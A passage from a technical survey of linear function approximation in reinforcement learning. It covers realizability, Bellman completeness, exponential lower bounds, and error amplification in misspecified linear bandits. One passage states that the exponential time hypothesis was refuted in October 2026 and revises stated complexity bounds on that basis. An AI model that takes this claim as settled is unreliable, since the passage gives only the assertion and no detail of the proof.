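The learner knows $\varphi$ but not $w$ or $\mu$. Any finite process qualifies if each state-action pair has its own indicator feature, although $d$ is then the number of pairs. $d$ can be smaller when each pair's next-state distribution is a mixture of $d$ fixed distributions. The pair's features are then the mixture weights, which are nonnegative and sum to one.

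For any function $v$ of the next state, the definition gives

$$\mathbb{E}[r+v(s')\mid s,a]=\varphi(s,a)^\top\Big(w+\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,v(s')\Big).$$

The mean of the one-step target is therefore linear for every $v$. Taking $v=v^\pi$ makes the left side equal to $q^\pi(s,a)$, which proves all-policy realizability. Taking $v(s')=\max_{a'}\varphi(s',a')^\top\theta$ proves completeness.

The definition is strict because two state-action pairs with the same features must have the same distribution over next states. The four-state example violates this, since both actions in $s_1$ have the feature vector $(1,0)$ but lead to different states.

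### Two conditions that do not imply each other

*Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020) separates the two conditions with a pair of small examples.

The first example is complete but not all-policy realizable. Each episode runs through one of two corridors, A or B, with only one action available and no reward until the last step, where the learner chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. The single feature equals 1 at every earlier step and equals the chosen number at the last. For any weight $\theta$ at the last step, the largest predicted value is $\max(0,\theta)$ in both corridors, so the one-step target is a constant, which the feature can represent exactly. The targets at earlier steps are also constant. But a policy that chooses 1 in A and 0 in B has earlier values of 1 in A and 0 in B. The features there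 are identical, so a linear function must predict the same value in both corridors, which gives $\eta=0.5$.

In the second example, every policy has linear values but completeness fails. All rewards are zero, and in each state the two actions have features $-1$ and $+1$ and lead to the same next state. Every action value is zero, so the weight 0 is exact. But if the weight at the next step is 1, the larger prediction there is 1, and the one-step target is 1 for both actions. A linear function must give the two actions opposite values, so the best fit predicts 0 for both, with an error of 1. No policy has a true weight of 1, but completeness still requires the target computed from that weight to be linear, because a learner that bootstraps from estimates may arrive at such a weight through noise.

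Ke and colleagues give a similar example with deterministic transitions. Two actions at the first step share a feature vector and have the same value, but lead to states with different features. A linear function can assign those states unequal values, which gives the two actions different one-step targets.

A process can satisfy both conditions without being a linear MDP. In an example from Zanette and colleagues, the learner starts in the middle of a line of positions and at each step moves left, moves right or stays. The episode is just long enough to collect a reward at either end, so staying or turning back even once forfeits it. The first feature is 1 for a right move that follows only right moves, the second is 1 for a left move that follows only left moves, and both are 0 for every other pair. Those other pairs have value zero under every policy, and two weights can match the remaining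 two values at each step. The one-step targets built from weights $(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ are $\max(0,\theta_1)$ and $\max(0,\theta_2)$ for the two special pairs and zero elsewhere, so completeness holds too. But pairs with the vector $(0,0)$ lead to many different positions, which a linear MDP does not allow. Che labels the overlap of the two conditions the linear MDP assumption, but this example shows that the overlap is larger.

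### Adding features

If a function is linear in some features, it remains linear after we add more, because the new features can have weight zero. This holds for $q^*$, for the values of one policy and for the values of all policies. Completeness can fail after we add features, because they create new linear functions at the next step, and the one-step targets built from these functions must also have linear means.

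In the corridor example, completeness fails if we add a second feature at the last step only, equal to 1 in corridor A and 0 in corridor B. A weight of 1 on this feature and 0 on the other gives a one-step target of 1 in A and 0 in B. At the preceding step the features are still identical in both corridors, so the best linear fit is off by 0.5. Adding the corridor feature at every step restores completeness. All-policy realizability then also holds, because two weights can fit any pair of values for A and B.

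Adding features can therefore break completeness, and restoring it may require adding still more. Ke and colleagues consider this a serious drawback for modern systems, whose neural networks have billions of parameters and leave little room for careful feature selection. Adding features does not break all-policy realizability, although it still raises $d$ and therefore the number of samples the guarantees require.

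### Randomized policies

Checking deterministic policies is enough to establish all-policy realizability. Zheng (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability*, proves that if every deterministic policy's value function is linear up to error $\eta$, with a weight vector of norm at most $B$, then so is every randomized policy's, with the same $\eta$ and $B$.

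The proof moves all the randomness to the start of the episode. Draw independent numbers $U_1,\dots,U_H$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and let the policy use $U_h$ to select its action at step $h$ with the right probabilities. Once the numbers have fixed values $u$, the policy is an ordinary deterministic one, $\pi^u$. Averaging over the draws gives

$$q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_U\big[q^{\pi^U}(s,a)\big].$$

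If each $\theta^u$ fits $q^{\pi^u}$ to within $\eta$ everywhere, the average weight vector $\mathbb{E}_U[\theta^U]$ fits $q^\pi$ to within $\eta$ and has norm at most $B$. In the four-state example, the step-2 weights are $(0,1)$ for a policy that goes left in $s_4$ and $(1,1)$ for one that goes right. A policy that goes right with probability $p$ has the weighted average $(p,1)$.

This completes the proof for finitely many states. With infinitely many, the vectors $\theta^u$ might vary so irregularly with $u$ that their average is undefined, so Zheng avoids averaging them. For any finite set of pairs, the vectors of values that some permitted weights fit to within $\eta$ form a closed, bounded, convex set. This set contains the values of each $\pi^u$, so it also contains their average. A compactness argument then yields one weight vector that works for all pairs.

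The result does not conflict with the earlier example of nonlinear mean returns, where each pair's data came from a different policy. Here the distribution over deterministic policies is the same for every pair, because the proof fixes the pair before averaging over the draws.

The lemma needs every deterministic policy to have linear values. In the two corridors, the policies that always choose 1 and always choose 0 both have linear values, but a policy that chooses 1 in corridor A and 0 in corridor B does not.

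### When only the optimal values are linear

A learner that wants a good policy might seem to need only $q^*$, since choosing the action with the highest $q^*$ is optimal. If $q^*=\varphi^\top\theta^*$, there are only $d$ unknown numbers to find at each step. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, nevertheless prove that finding them can take exponentially many samples, even with a simulator that the learner can reset to any state. Any planner that guarantees a policy within $9/128$ of optimal needs, in the worst case, at least

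$$\min\big(e^{\Omega(d)},\ \Omega(2^H)\big)$$

queries, where $\Omega$ hides constant factors.

The construction hides one good action among a huge number of actions. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives exponentially many unit vectors in $d-1$ dimensions that are nearly perpendicular to each other, and each action $a$ is assigned one of them, $v_a$. One action $a^*$ is optimal wherever it is still available, and the weights of $q^*$ are proportional to $(1,v_{a^*})$. Taking $a^*$ gives its full value immediately and ends the useful part of the episode. Any other new action leads one level deeper into a tree, with no reward until the last level. The reward the other actions give there is a coin toss whose probability depends very slightly on $a^*$.

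At the first step, $a^*$ is better than every other action by at least $1/4$. This advantage shrinks geometrically with depth and is exponentially small by the last level. A planner can either try actions until it finds $a^*$ or toss the coins at the last level often enough to detect their tiny bias. Both take exponentially many queries.

The constants in the exponent are small, though Weisz and colleagues did not try to optimize them. When the vectors have inner products of at most $1/4$, the construction has about $e^{(d-1)/128}$ actions, which is 6 million for $d=2001$ but only 2 for $d=101$. Weisz and colleagues also give an upper bound for short horizons, showing that least-squares regression on one-step targets finds a $\delta$-optimal policy with about $H^5d^{H+1}/\delta^2$ queries, which is polynomial in $d$ if $H$ is fixed. The random rewards at the last level also matter, because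 if rewards and transitions are all deterministic, an algorithm by Wen and Van Roy takes suboptimal actions at most $d$ times, however many episodes it plays.

The construction relies on exponentially small differences between actions. If the best action in every state instead beats the second best by a constant gap, a polynomial number of samples suffices with a simulator, but not in online learning. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) constructs processes with linear $q^*$ and a gap of at least $1/24$ in which an online learner needs $2^{\Omega(\min(d,H))}$ samples to come within 0.05 of the optimal value, even if it only has to succeed with probability 0.1.

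Each of these processes has about $e^{d/288}$ ordinary states, one for each action, and a terminal state. Action $a$ taken in the state of another action $b$ leads to the state of $a$ with probability

$$c(b,a)=v_b^\top v_a+\tfrac13,$$

and otherwise to the terminal state. The inner products are at most $1/6$ in absolute value, so this probability lies between $1/6$ and $1/2$. The exception is the optimal action $a^*$, which always leads to the terminal state but pays $c(b,a^*)$ immediately. The other actions pay $-\tfrac13c(b,a)$, which cancels the constant part of the next state's value and leaves

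$$q^*(b,a)=c(b,a)\,v_a^\top v_{a^*}.$$

This is linear in the features $c(b,a)\,v_a$, with weights $v_{a^*}$. (One extra feature handles the terminal state and an action that repeats its own state.)

Before the last step, the learner gets no information about $a^*$ from rewards or transitions unless it takes $a^*$. At the last step, the reward of each state-action pair equals its $q^*$ value, but the learner rarely reaches that step in an ordinary state. In a 20-step episode, the chance of doing so is at most $2^{-19}$, about one in 524,000. A simulator removes this obstacle because the learner can start at the last step and observe the rewards of a set of pairs whose features span the space, which determine the weights.

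This process violates all-policy realizability. At the last step, a policy can choose a better or a worse action independently in each of the exponentially many states. The action values one step earlier would have to be linear for every combination of these choices, which is impossible with only $d+1$ weights.

Both constructions need exponentially many actions, so they do not rule out efficient planning with a small action set. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz and Szepesvári, 2021) shows that an exponential lower bound already holds when the number of actions is of order $\min(d^{1/4},H^{1/2})$. The bound covers linear $q^*$, linear optimal state values $v^*$, and the case where both are linear on the states reachable from the start. With a fixed number of actions, the planner TensorPlan needs only polynomially many queries if both are linear on the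 reachable states, or if only $q^*$ is linear and transitions are deterministic.

### What the stronger assumptions allow online

Each of the stronger assumptions brings the number of samples down to a polynomial in $d$ and $H$. The amount of computation separates them.

| Assumption | Samples in online learning | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear $q^*$ | exponential in the worst case | |
| All-policy realizability | polynomial | efficient algorithm for deterministic transitions |
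| Bellman completeness | polynomial | efficient algorithms for deterministic transitions or few actions |
| Linear MDP | polynomial | efficient |

The difference comes from how the learner explores. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues for linear MDPs fits one-step targets and adds to its predictions a bonus proportional to $\|\varphi(s,a)\|_{V_n^{-1}}$, a factor in the confidence bound for least squares. This bonus leads the learner to try feature directions that are rare in the data. Over $T$ total steps, its loss relative to the optimal policy is of order $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ up to logarithmic factors, and neither this loss nor the running time depends on the number of states. If the transition probabilities are within $\zeta$ of linear in total variation, the loss grows by a term of order $\zeta dHT$.

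The bonus makes the value estimate nonlinear. This is not a problem in a linear MDP, where the one-step target has a linear mean for any function $v$. Bellman completeness guarantees a linear mean only when $v$ is linear, so with a bonus the mean may not be linear. ELEANOR, the algorithm of Zanette and colleagues, keeps every estimate linear. It searches jointly over the weights of all steps for the most optimistic combination consistent with the data. It needs only polynomially many samples, but nobody has found an efficient way to do the search in general.

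In *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026) solve the case where transitions are deterministic but rewards and start states can be random. Their algorithm works forward through the steps and builds a small set of policies whose feature vectors span the relevant directions. It needs to find the best action in a given state for given weights, which it can do by trying every action if the action set is finite. An earlier algorithm by Golowich and Moitra allows random transitions, but its computation grows exponentially with the number of actions.

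According to Ke and colleagues, all earlier polynomial-time algorithms for learning under all-policy realizability needed a simulator that could at least return to visited states. They describe their own algorithm as the first efficient one for online learning with deterministic transitions. For recorded data, all-policy realizability is not sufficient even when the data cover every feature direction.

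### When only some policies have linear values

Linear $q^*$ is too weak for efficient learning, while all-policy realizability is sufficient with a simulator. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, study an assumption between the two, in which values are linear only for a given set of policies. The learner has a full simulator and must do nearly as well as the best policy in the set. Their results concern computing time, whereas the lower bounds for linear $q^*$ concern the number of samples.

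In Karimi and Tan's first setting, the set contains greedy policies, which choose the action that maximizes $\varphi'(s,a)^\top\theta'$ for some weights $\theta'$ and a second feature map $\varphi'$. They prove that coming within 0.05 of the best such policy is NP-hard, even with two actions and deterministic transitions.

The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a decision process. The formula is a list of clauses, each satisfied if at least one of three conditions on true-or-false variables holds. At step $h$ the learner sets the $h$-th variable, and at the end it receives the fraction of clauses satisfied as its reward. The map $\varphi'$ does not depend on the values of earlier variables, so each greedy policy makes a fixed sequence of choices, which gives one assignment of the variables.

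The values of these policies are linear in features that record which clauses the learner has already satisfied and what remains of the others. Karimi and Tan use the formula

$$(x_1\vee\neg x_2\vee x_3)\wedge(\neg x_1\vee x_2\vee\neg x_3).$$

Setting $x_1$ to false satisfies the second clause and leaves $\neg x_2\vee x_3$ of the first. Setting $x_1$ to true satisfies the first clause and leaves $x_2\vee\neg x_3$ of the second. For a policy that then sets $x_2$ to true and $x_3$ to false, the weights are $1/2$ for a satisfied clause, $1/2$ for $x_2\vee\neg x_3$, and 0 for $\neg x_2\vee x_3$. Setting $x_1$ to false therefore has value 0.5, and setting it to true has value 1. With $n$ variables there are on the order of $n^3$ possible remainders, so the length of the feature vectors is polynomial in $n$.

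If the formula is satisfiable, a policy within 0.05 of the best one satisfies at least 95% of the clauses. Håstad proved that guaranteeing more than $7/8$ of them is NP-hard, so an efficient learner would imply $\mathrm{P}=\mathrm{NP}$.

Karimi and Tan's assumption, which they describe as stronger than linear $q^*$, is stronger only if the policy set contains a policy that is optimal from every state. In their construction it generally doesn't, because the best continuation depends on earlier choices that the greedy policies ignore, so $q^*$ need not be linear. Their result also relies on different feature maps for the policies and for their values, and they leave open whether the problem stays hard when the two maps are the same.

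Their second setting replaces greedy policies with softmax policies, which choose action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\varphi'(s,a)^\top\theta'}$. They state that no randomized algorithm can solve this problem in time $\exp\big(o(d^{1/3}/\mathrm{polylog}(d^{1/3}))\big)$ with error probability $1/10$. This bound assumes the randomized exponential time hypothesis, the hypothesis that, for some constant $c>0$, no randomized algorithm solves 3-SAT with $n$ variables in time $2^{cn}$.

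That assumption is false. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The refutation also disproves the randomized hypothesis, because a subexponential-time algorithm for 3-SAT contradicts both. The exponential bound for softmax policies is therefore no longer supported, although the refutation does not provide a faster learner.

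The greedy result assumes only $\mathrm{P}\neq\mathrm{NP}$, so it still holds. Karimi and Tan also describe the softmax problem as NP-hard, based on a reduction from a version of the same clause-satisfaction problem. That reduction does not depend on the refuted hypothesis, so a randomized polynomial-time learner for softmax policies would still imply $\mathrm{NP}=\mathrm{RP}$, where RP is the class of problems that randomized algorithms solve in polynomial time with one-sided error. The sample lower bounds for linear $q^*$ also still hold, because they use no complexity assumption.

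## How small feature errors grow in a least-squares fit

When a value function is nearly linear, some weight vector predicts it to within $\eta$ everywhere, but the error of the least-squares fit can be larger than $\eta$ by a factor of order $\sqrt d$, even with unlimited noiseless data. A bandit problem with one step, one state and $k$ actions is the simplest setting that shows this. Each action has a feature vector $a$ and a mean reward $\mu_a$, and some $\theta$ satisfies $|\mu_a-a^\top\theta|\le\eta$ for every action. We first assume that rewards are noiseless, so one query of an action reveals $\mu_a$ exactly.

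### How the errors add up

Let $d=100$ and $\eta=0.01$. Suppose the learner queries 100 actions whose feature vectors are the coordinate vectors $e_1,\dots,e_{100}$, and each action has value 0.01. Least squares fits these values exactly by giving every feature the weight 0.01. Another action has the feature vector $b=(0.1,\dots,0.1)$, which also has length 1. The fit predicts that its value is $100\times0.1\times0.01=0.1$. If its true value is $-0.01$, the error is 0.11, even though the zero weight vector predicts every value to within $\eta$.

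Each weight is off by only $\eta$, but the errors have the same sign, so they add up in the prediction for $b$. In $d$ dimensions each entry of $b$ is $1/\sqrt d$, so the prediction is $d\cdot\eta/\sqrt d=\eta\sqrt d$ and the error is $\eta(1+\sqrt d)$.

A query of $b$ would expose the mistake. But there are $2^{100}$ vectors with entries $\pm0.1$, and the learner cannot query them all.

### One good action among nearly orthogonal vectors

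For some feature sets, no choice of queries prevents small feature errors from growing. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved this for sequential problems in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, and Lattimore and colleagues reduced the argument to a bandit problem.

Suppose the actions are $k$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, and any two different actions have an inner product of at most $\eta$ in absolute value. Such vectors exist whenever $d\ge 8\log k/\eta^2$, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. One action $a^*$ has reward 1, and all the others have reward 0. The weights $\theta=a^*$ predict exactly 1 for $a^*$ and between $-\eta$ and $\eta$ for every other action, so the misspecification is at most $\eta$, whichever action is $a^*$.

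Knowing the features and $\eta$ thus does not rule out any action. Querying a wrong action returns 0 and rules out only that action, so finding $a^*$ takes about $k/2$ queries on average.

The same construction works for a hidden reward of any size $\delta>\eta$, if the inner products are at most $\eta/\delta$. For suitable features, a learner that always comes within less than $\delta$ of the best reward then needs at least

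$$\frac12\exp\Big(\frac{d-1}{8}\Big(\frac{\eta}{\delta}\Big)^2\Big)$$

queries in the worst case. The table gives the value of this bound for three dimensions.

| $d$ | $\delta=2\eta$ | $\delta=5\eta$ | $\delta=10\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | under 1 | under 1 |
| 1,000 | $2\times10^{13}$ | 74 | 2 |
| 10,000 | $10^{135}$ | $3\times10^{21}$ | 134,000 |

The bound is very large when $\delta$ is a small multiple of $\eta$, but it stops being useful once $\delta$ reaches about $\eta\sqrt{d/8}$. It provides very little information for 100 features.

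The original version by Du and colleagues needs only two actions per state. Each episode follows one of the $2^H$ paths through a binary tree, and one path ends in a reward. Setting $k=2^H$ in the condition on $d$ gives a misspecification of order $\sqrt{H/d}$. For $H=20$ and $\eta=0.1$, about 11,000 features are enough to approximate the values for roughly a million paths, but a learner still has to try half a million of them on average. The bound holds for the action values of all policies, and it holds even if the learner knows every transition, so the difficulty does not come from exploring an unknown environment.

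How much this matters in practice depends on the features. Du and colleagues say that almost all feature maps produce a hard instance of their construction. *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (Van Roy and Dong, 2019) points out that the features in the hard example are uninformative, even though they allow an accurate approximation. Both statements are right. Random directions are nearly orthogonal, so the reward of one action is almost no guide to the reward of another. It can be a better guide when an engineer has chosen features that give similar actions similar vectors.

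### Choosing the queries by optimal design

If the learner accepts an error of order $\eta\sqrt d$, the number of queries it needs no longer depends on $k$. The learner achieves this by choosing which actions to query so that no feature vector lies far outside the range of the data.

A design $\rho$ assigns weights to the actions that sum to one. Define

$$G(\rho)=\sum_a\rho(a)\,aa^\top,\qquad g(\rho)=\max_b\ b^\top G(\rho)^{-1}b .$$

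The quantity $b^\top G(\rho)^{-1}b$ is large if $b$ points in a direction that the design barely covers. Its average over the design is $\sum_a\rho(a)\,a^\top G(\rho)^{-1}a=\operatorname{tr}(G(\rho)^{-1}G(\rho))=d$, so its maximum $g(\rho)$ cannot be less than $d$. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem (1960) states that some design attains $g(\rho)=d$, that the designs that do so are the ones that maximize $\log\det G(\rho)$, and that one of them uses at most $d(d+1)/2$ actions. These actions lie on the surface of the smallest ellipsoid centered at the origin that contains all the feature vectors.

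Allowing $g(\rho)\le2d$ reduces the number of actions to at most $4d\log\log d+16$. Lattimore and colleagues query each of them once and compute the least-squares fit with weights $\rho$. To bound its error, write $\mu_a=a^\top\theta+\Delta_a$ with $|\Delta_a|\le\eta$. The formula for the fit gives

$$\hat\theta-\theta=G^{-1}\sum_a\rho(a)\,\Delta_a\,a,$$

and for any action $b$,

$$\begin{aligned}
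|b^\top(\hat\theta-\theta)|&\le\eta\sum_a\rho(a)\,|b^\top G^{-1}a|\\
&\le\eta\sqrt{\sum_a\rho(a)\,(b^\top G^{-1}a)^2}\\
&=\eta\sqrt{b^\top G^{-1}b}\ \le\ \eta\sqrt{2d}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first step replaces every $\Delta_a$ with its largest possible size. The second holds because an average of absolute values is at most the square root of the average of their squares. The sum under the root is $b^\top G^{-1}GG^{-1}b = b^\top G^{-1}b$. The true value of $b$ may differ from $b^\top\theta$ by up to another $\eta$, so the total error is at most $\eta(1+\sqrt{2d})$.

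For $d=100$ and $\eta=0.01$, the design has at most 627 actions and the error is at most 0.151, regardless of the total number of actions. If the learner then takes the action with the highest prediction, that action's value is at most 0.303 below the best action's, twice the error bound, because the learner may overrate the chosen action and underrate the best one. An exactly optimal design may need 5,050 queries and lowers the error bound to $\eta(1+\sqrt d)=0.11$. The coordinate-vector example has exactly this error, and its equal weights on $e_1,\dots,e_{100}$ form an optimal design if no feature vector is longer than 1.

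If each observed value is off by up to $\beta$, the same proof gives a bound of $\eta+(\eta+\beta)\sqrt{2d}$, which is 0.29 for $\beta=0.01$. Policy iteration from complete rollouts uses this version because averages of rollouts are never exact. Finding the design takes on the order of $kd^2$ steps, up to a small logarithmic factor, because the algorithm has to examine the features of every action.

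The upper and lower bounds agree on the order $\eta\sqrt d$ but not on the constants. For 100 features, neither shows whether a few hundred queries are always enough to find an action within, say, $5\eta$ of the best. In the tree with 11,000 features, $\eta=0.1$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the upper bound is about 15, so it guarantees nothing, as the lower bound requires.

Knowing that few features matter helps somewhat. Dong and Yang (2023), in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?*, assume that only $s$ of the $d$ weights are nonzero. Their algorithm lays a grid over the possible weight vectors and eliminates those that conflict with an observed reward. With on the order of $\binom ds\eta^{-s}$ queries, it reaches an error of order $\eta$, without the factor $\sqrt d$. This number is polynomial in $d$ for fixed $s$, but it is about 50 million when $d=100$, $s=2$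 and $\eta=0.01$. They also prove that keeping the error below order $s^{c}\eta$ for some $c<1$ requires a number of queries that grows exponentially in $s$.

### Noisy rewards and repeated choices

With noisy rewards, the usual measure is regret, the total reward a learner loses over $n$ rounds compared with always taking the best action. Lattimore and colleagues compute a near-optimal design over the actions still in contention, play those actions in proportion to their weights, and drop every action whose prediction is clearly behind the leader's. They then double the number of plays and repeat. The regret is at most a constant times

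$$\sqrt{dn\log(nk)}+\eta\,n\sqrt d\,\log n .$$

The first term comes from noise, and its share per round shrinks toward zero. The second comes from misspecification and amounts to a loss of about $\eta\sqrt d$ in every round, up to the logarithm. For suitable features, every algorithm has a regret of at least

$$\eta\,\min\Big(n,\frac{k-1}2\Big)\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{8\log k}}$$

for some rewards. With 10,000 features, 20,001 actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about $11\eta$ per round.

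The elimination algorithm does not need to know $\eta$, but a learner that must certify its answer does. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) widens each confidence interval by $\sqrt d$ times a known bound on the misspecification. It also shows that without such a bound the linear model is effectively no help for certification, since the minimum number of samples is the same as for actions with no features.

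### Average error and a change of distribution

The factor $\sqrt d$ does not apply to the average error under the sampling distribution, because least squares converges to the linear fit with the smallest mean squared error under that distribution. The root-mean-square error of this fit is at most $\eta$. In the coordinate-vector example it is zero, because the fit matches all 100 queried actions. Du and colleagues therefore interpret their lower bound as a distribution mismatch, where the learner does not know the distribution under which the error should be small.

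The error can be amplified again when the fit is used under a different distribution. Let $C$ be the largest ratio of a pair's probability under the new distribution to its probability under the sampling distribution, the single-step analogue of concentrability. The mean squared error can grow by at most a factor of $C$, to at most $C\eta^2$. In the earlier example with features 1 and 2 and true values 1 and 3, the second pair made up 10% of the data. Using the fit only on that pair gives $C=10$, so the root-mean-squared error is at most $\sqrt{10}/3=1.05$. The actual error is 0.69.

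*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows that the mean squared error of least squares can come arbitrarily close to $C\eta^2$. The construction has only two candidate functions. Suppose the true function is zero, $\eta=0.05$ and $C=100$. The first candidate equals 0.05 everywhere. The second equals almost 0.5 on a region with 1% of the data and zero elsewhere. Their mean squared errors on the data are $0.05^2=0.0025$ and slightly less than $0.01\times0.5^2=0.0025$, so least squares selects the second. If all future cases fall in the 1% region, the second candidate's mean squared error is almost $C\eta^2=0.25$, nearly 100 times that of the first.

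If the new distribution includes feature vectors that never occurred in the data, $C$ is infinite and the amplification can be arbitrarily large even with two features. Lattimore and colleagues use such a case to show that LinUCB can fail when the available actions change over time. LinUCB is a standard algorithm that adds a confidence bonus to each least-squares prediction and takes the action with the highest total.

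In their example, the true weights are $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$. During the first half of the rounds, only one action is available in each round, alternately $(\eta,0)$ and $(0,\eta)$. The true weights give these actions linear values of $\eta/2$ and $-\eta/2$, but misfits of $-\eta$ and $+\eta$ change the values to $-\eta/2$ and $\eta/2$. Least squares therefore gives weights close to $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. In the second half, the learner chooses between $(2,1)$, whose value is 0.5, and $(0,0)$, whose value is 0. The learned weights predict $-0.5$ for $(2,1)$, so if the first half is long enough to make the bonus small, LinUCB chooses $(0,0)$ in every later round. With $\eta=0.01$, the prediction error of 1 is a hundred times the misspecification.

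The misfits do so much damage because the early feature vectors are as short as the misfits are large. Lattimore and colleagues repair the algorithm by adding to the bonus the largest effect that misfits of size $\eta$ could have had on the prediction,

$$\eta\sum_{s}\big|a^\top G_t^{-1}X_s\big|,$$

where $X_s$ is the feature vector from round $s$ and $G_t=I+\sum_s X_sX_s^\top$. The regret is then of order $d\sqrt n\log n+\eta n\sqrt{d\log n}$, but the learner has to know $\eta$.

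### Regression on the region of disagreement

In the two-candidate example, least squares selects the bad function because that function is slightly better than the good one on 99% of the data. Those small gains outweigh a large error on the remaining 1%. Amortila and colleagues remove the small gains from the comparison. Their disagreement-based regression compares two functions only where their predictions differ by at least a threshold $\tau$, and selects

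$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f}\ \max_{g}\ \frac1n\sum_{i:\,|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|\ge\tau}\Big[(f(x_i)-y_i)^2-(g(x_i)-y_i)^2\Big],$$

where $f$ and $g$ range over all candidates, $x_i$ is the $i$th input and $y_i$ its observed target.

With $\tau=3\eta=0.15$, the two candidates in the example disagree only on the 1% region. The bad function's squared error there is almost 0.25 and the good function's is 0.0025, so the good function wins.

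In general, some candidate $\bar f$ is within $\eta$ of the truth everywhere, although the learner does not know which. The maximum over $g$ ensures that every $f$ also faces $\bar f$. Wherever $f$ and $\bar f$ differ by less than $3\eta$, $f$ is within $4\eta$ of the truth, so ignoring those points is safe. Wherever they differ by more, $\bar f$ is closer to the truth, so $f$ cannot make up for a large error with small gains elsewhere. The resulting mean squared error under any new distribution with ratio at most $C$ is, with high probability, at most

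$$17\eta^2+O\Big(\frac{C\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}n\Big)$$

for a finite set $\mathcal F$ of candidates and failure probability $\delta$. The 17 is $4^2+1$. The ratio $C$ now multiplies only the statistical term, which vanishes with more data, and the limiting root-mean-square error is about $4.1\eta$.

This is compatible with the lower bound for nearly orthogonal vectors. In that setting, the learner must handle any of $k$ actions, and however it spreads its samples, some action gets at most a $1/k$ share. The ratio $C$ is therefore at least $k$, and the statistical term becomes small only after more than $k$ samples. The factor $\sqrt d$ comes from predicting for actions that are not in the data.

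Amortila and colleagues use the method for offline and online reinforcement learning, but mainly to show what is statistically possible. The condition $|f-g|\ge\tau$ makes the objective neither smooth nor convex, and they say the method does not appear computationally tractable. They also rely on the best candidate's error being bounded at every point. If that error is small only on average under the sampling distribution, the amplification can occur with any method that must return one of the candidates.

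### Features that amplify less

The factor $\sqrt d$ is a worst case over feature maps. For a given map and sampling distribution, Maran and Szepesvári (2025), in *Beyond Least Squares*, identify the Lebesgue constant $\Lambda$ as the number that determines the amplification. It is the largest value that the least-squares limit can take at any point when the function being fitted stays between $-1$ and $1$. The target is the sum of its best linear fit and a remainder of size at most $\eta$. Least squares reproduces the linear part exactly and maps the remainder to a function of size at most $\Lambda\eta$, so the total error is at most $(1+\Lambda)\eta$. For some targets, the error is at least about $(\Lambda-1)\eta$.

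In the coordinate-vector example with all the sign vectors included, $\Lambda=\sqrt d=10$. Other feature maps do much better:

- If each feature indicates one cell of a partition, the fit is the average within each cell. An average of values between $-1$ and $1$ stays in that range, so $\Lambda=1$ for every sampling distribution.
- For splines and wavelets under uniform sampling, $\Lambda$ stays bounded as $d$ grows.
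- For Fourier features under uniform sampling, it grows like $\log d$.

Polynomials on an interval amplify the error more. Maran and Szepesvári say the amplification grows at order $d$ under uniform sampling, but the standard asymptotics of Legendre polynomials give only $\sqrt d$, which fits the values of 1, 1.67 and 2.18 for constants, straight lines and parabolas. Either way, the amplification increases without limit as the degree rises, and the largest errors appear near the ends of the interval. An ordinary ridge penalty does not help, but adding further polynomials and penalizing only those can keep the amplification bounded.

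*Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* extends the analysis to kernel regression, which is linear regression on infinitely many features with a penalty $\tau$. The fit multiplies the contribution of the feature with eigenvalue $\mu_i$ by $h_i=\mu_i/(\tau+\mu_i)$. The sum of these factors is the effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$, which replaces $d$. For features bounded by 1, the general bound on the amplification is $\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$.

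Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, show that for inputs in one dimension and Fourier features, the amplification is at most of order

$$\sum_i|h_{i+1}-h_i|\,\log(e+i).$$

If the eigenvalues never increase with frequency, the factors $h_i$ fall steadily from at most 1 to 0, and the sum is only of order $\log(1/\tau)$. With eigenvalues $1/i^2$ and $\tau=10^{-8}$, the effective dimension is about 15,700 and its square root is about 125, while $\log(1/\tau)$ is about 18. For products of such kernels on $m$-dimensional inputs, the order becomes $(\log(1/\tau))^{2m-1}$.

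Requiring Fourier features excludes common kernels such as the squared exponential on a bounded interval, although a periodic version of the kernel has them and differs little from the original if correlations fade quickly with distance. The order of the eigenvalues also matters. The same paper constructs a kernel with irregular eigenvalues for which the amplification does reach order $\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$.

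When the learner chooses its own inputs, the sampling distribution keeps changing, so $\Lambda$ no longer applies directly. Maran and Szepesvári split the input space into smaller cubes as data accumulate and fit each cube separately, so misfits in one region cannot distort predictions in another. Under conditions that the common Matérn kernels satisfy, this reduces the misspecification part of the regret over $n$ rounds from order $\sqrt{\gamma_n}\,n\eta$ to order $n\eta$, up to logarithms. Here $\gamma_n$ measures the complexity of the kernel and takes the place of the dimension.

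### When the best action still ranks first

A learner can still choose the best action from inaccurate value estimates if that action has the highest estimate. The bound for near-optimal designs guarantees this when the best action's true value exceeds every other action's by more than $2\eta(1+\sqrt{2d})$, which is about 0.303 for $d=100$ and $\eta=0.01$.

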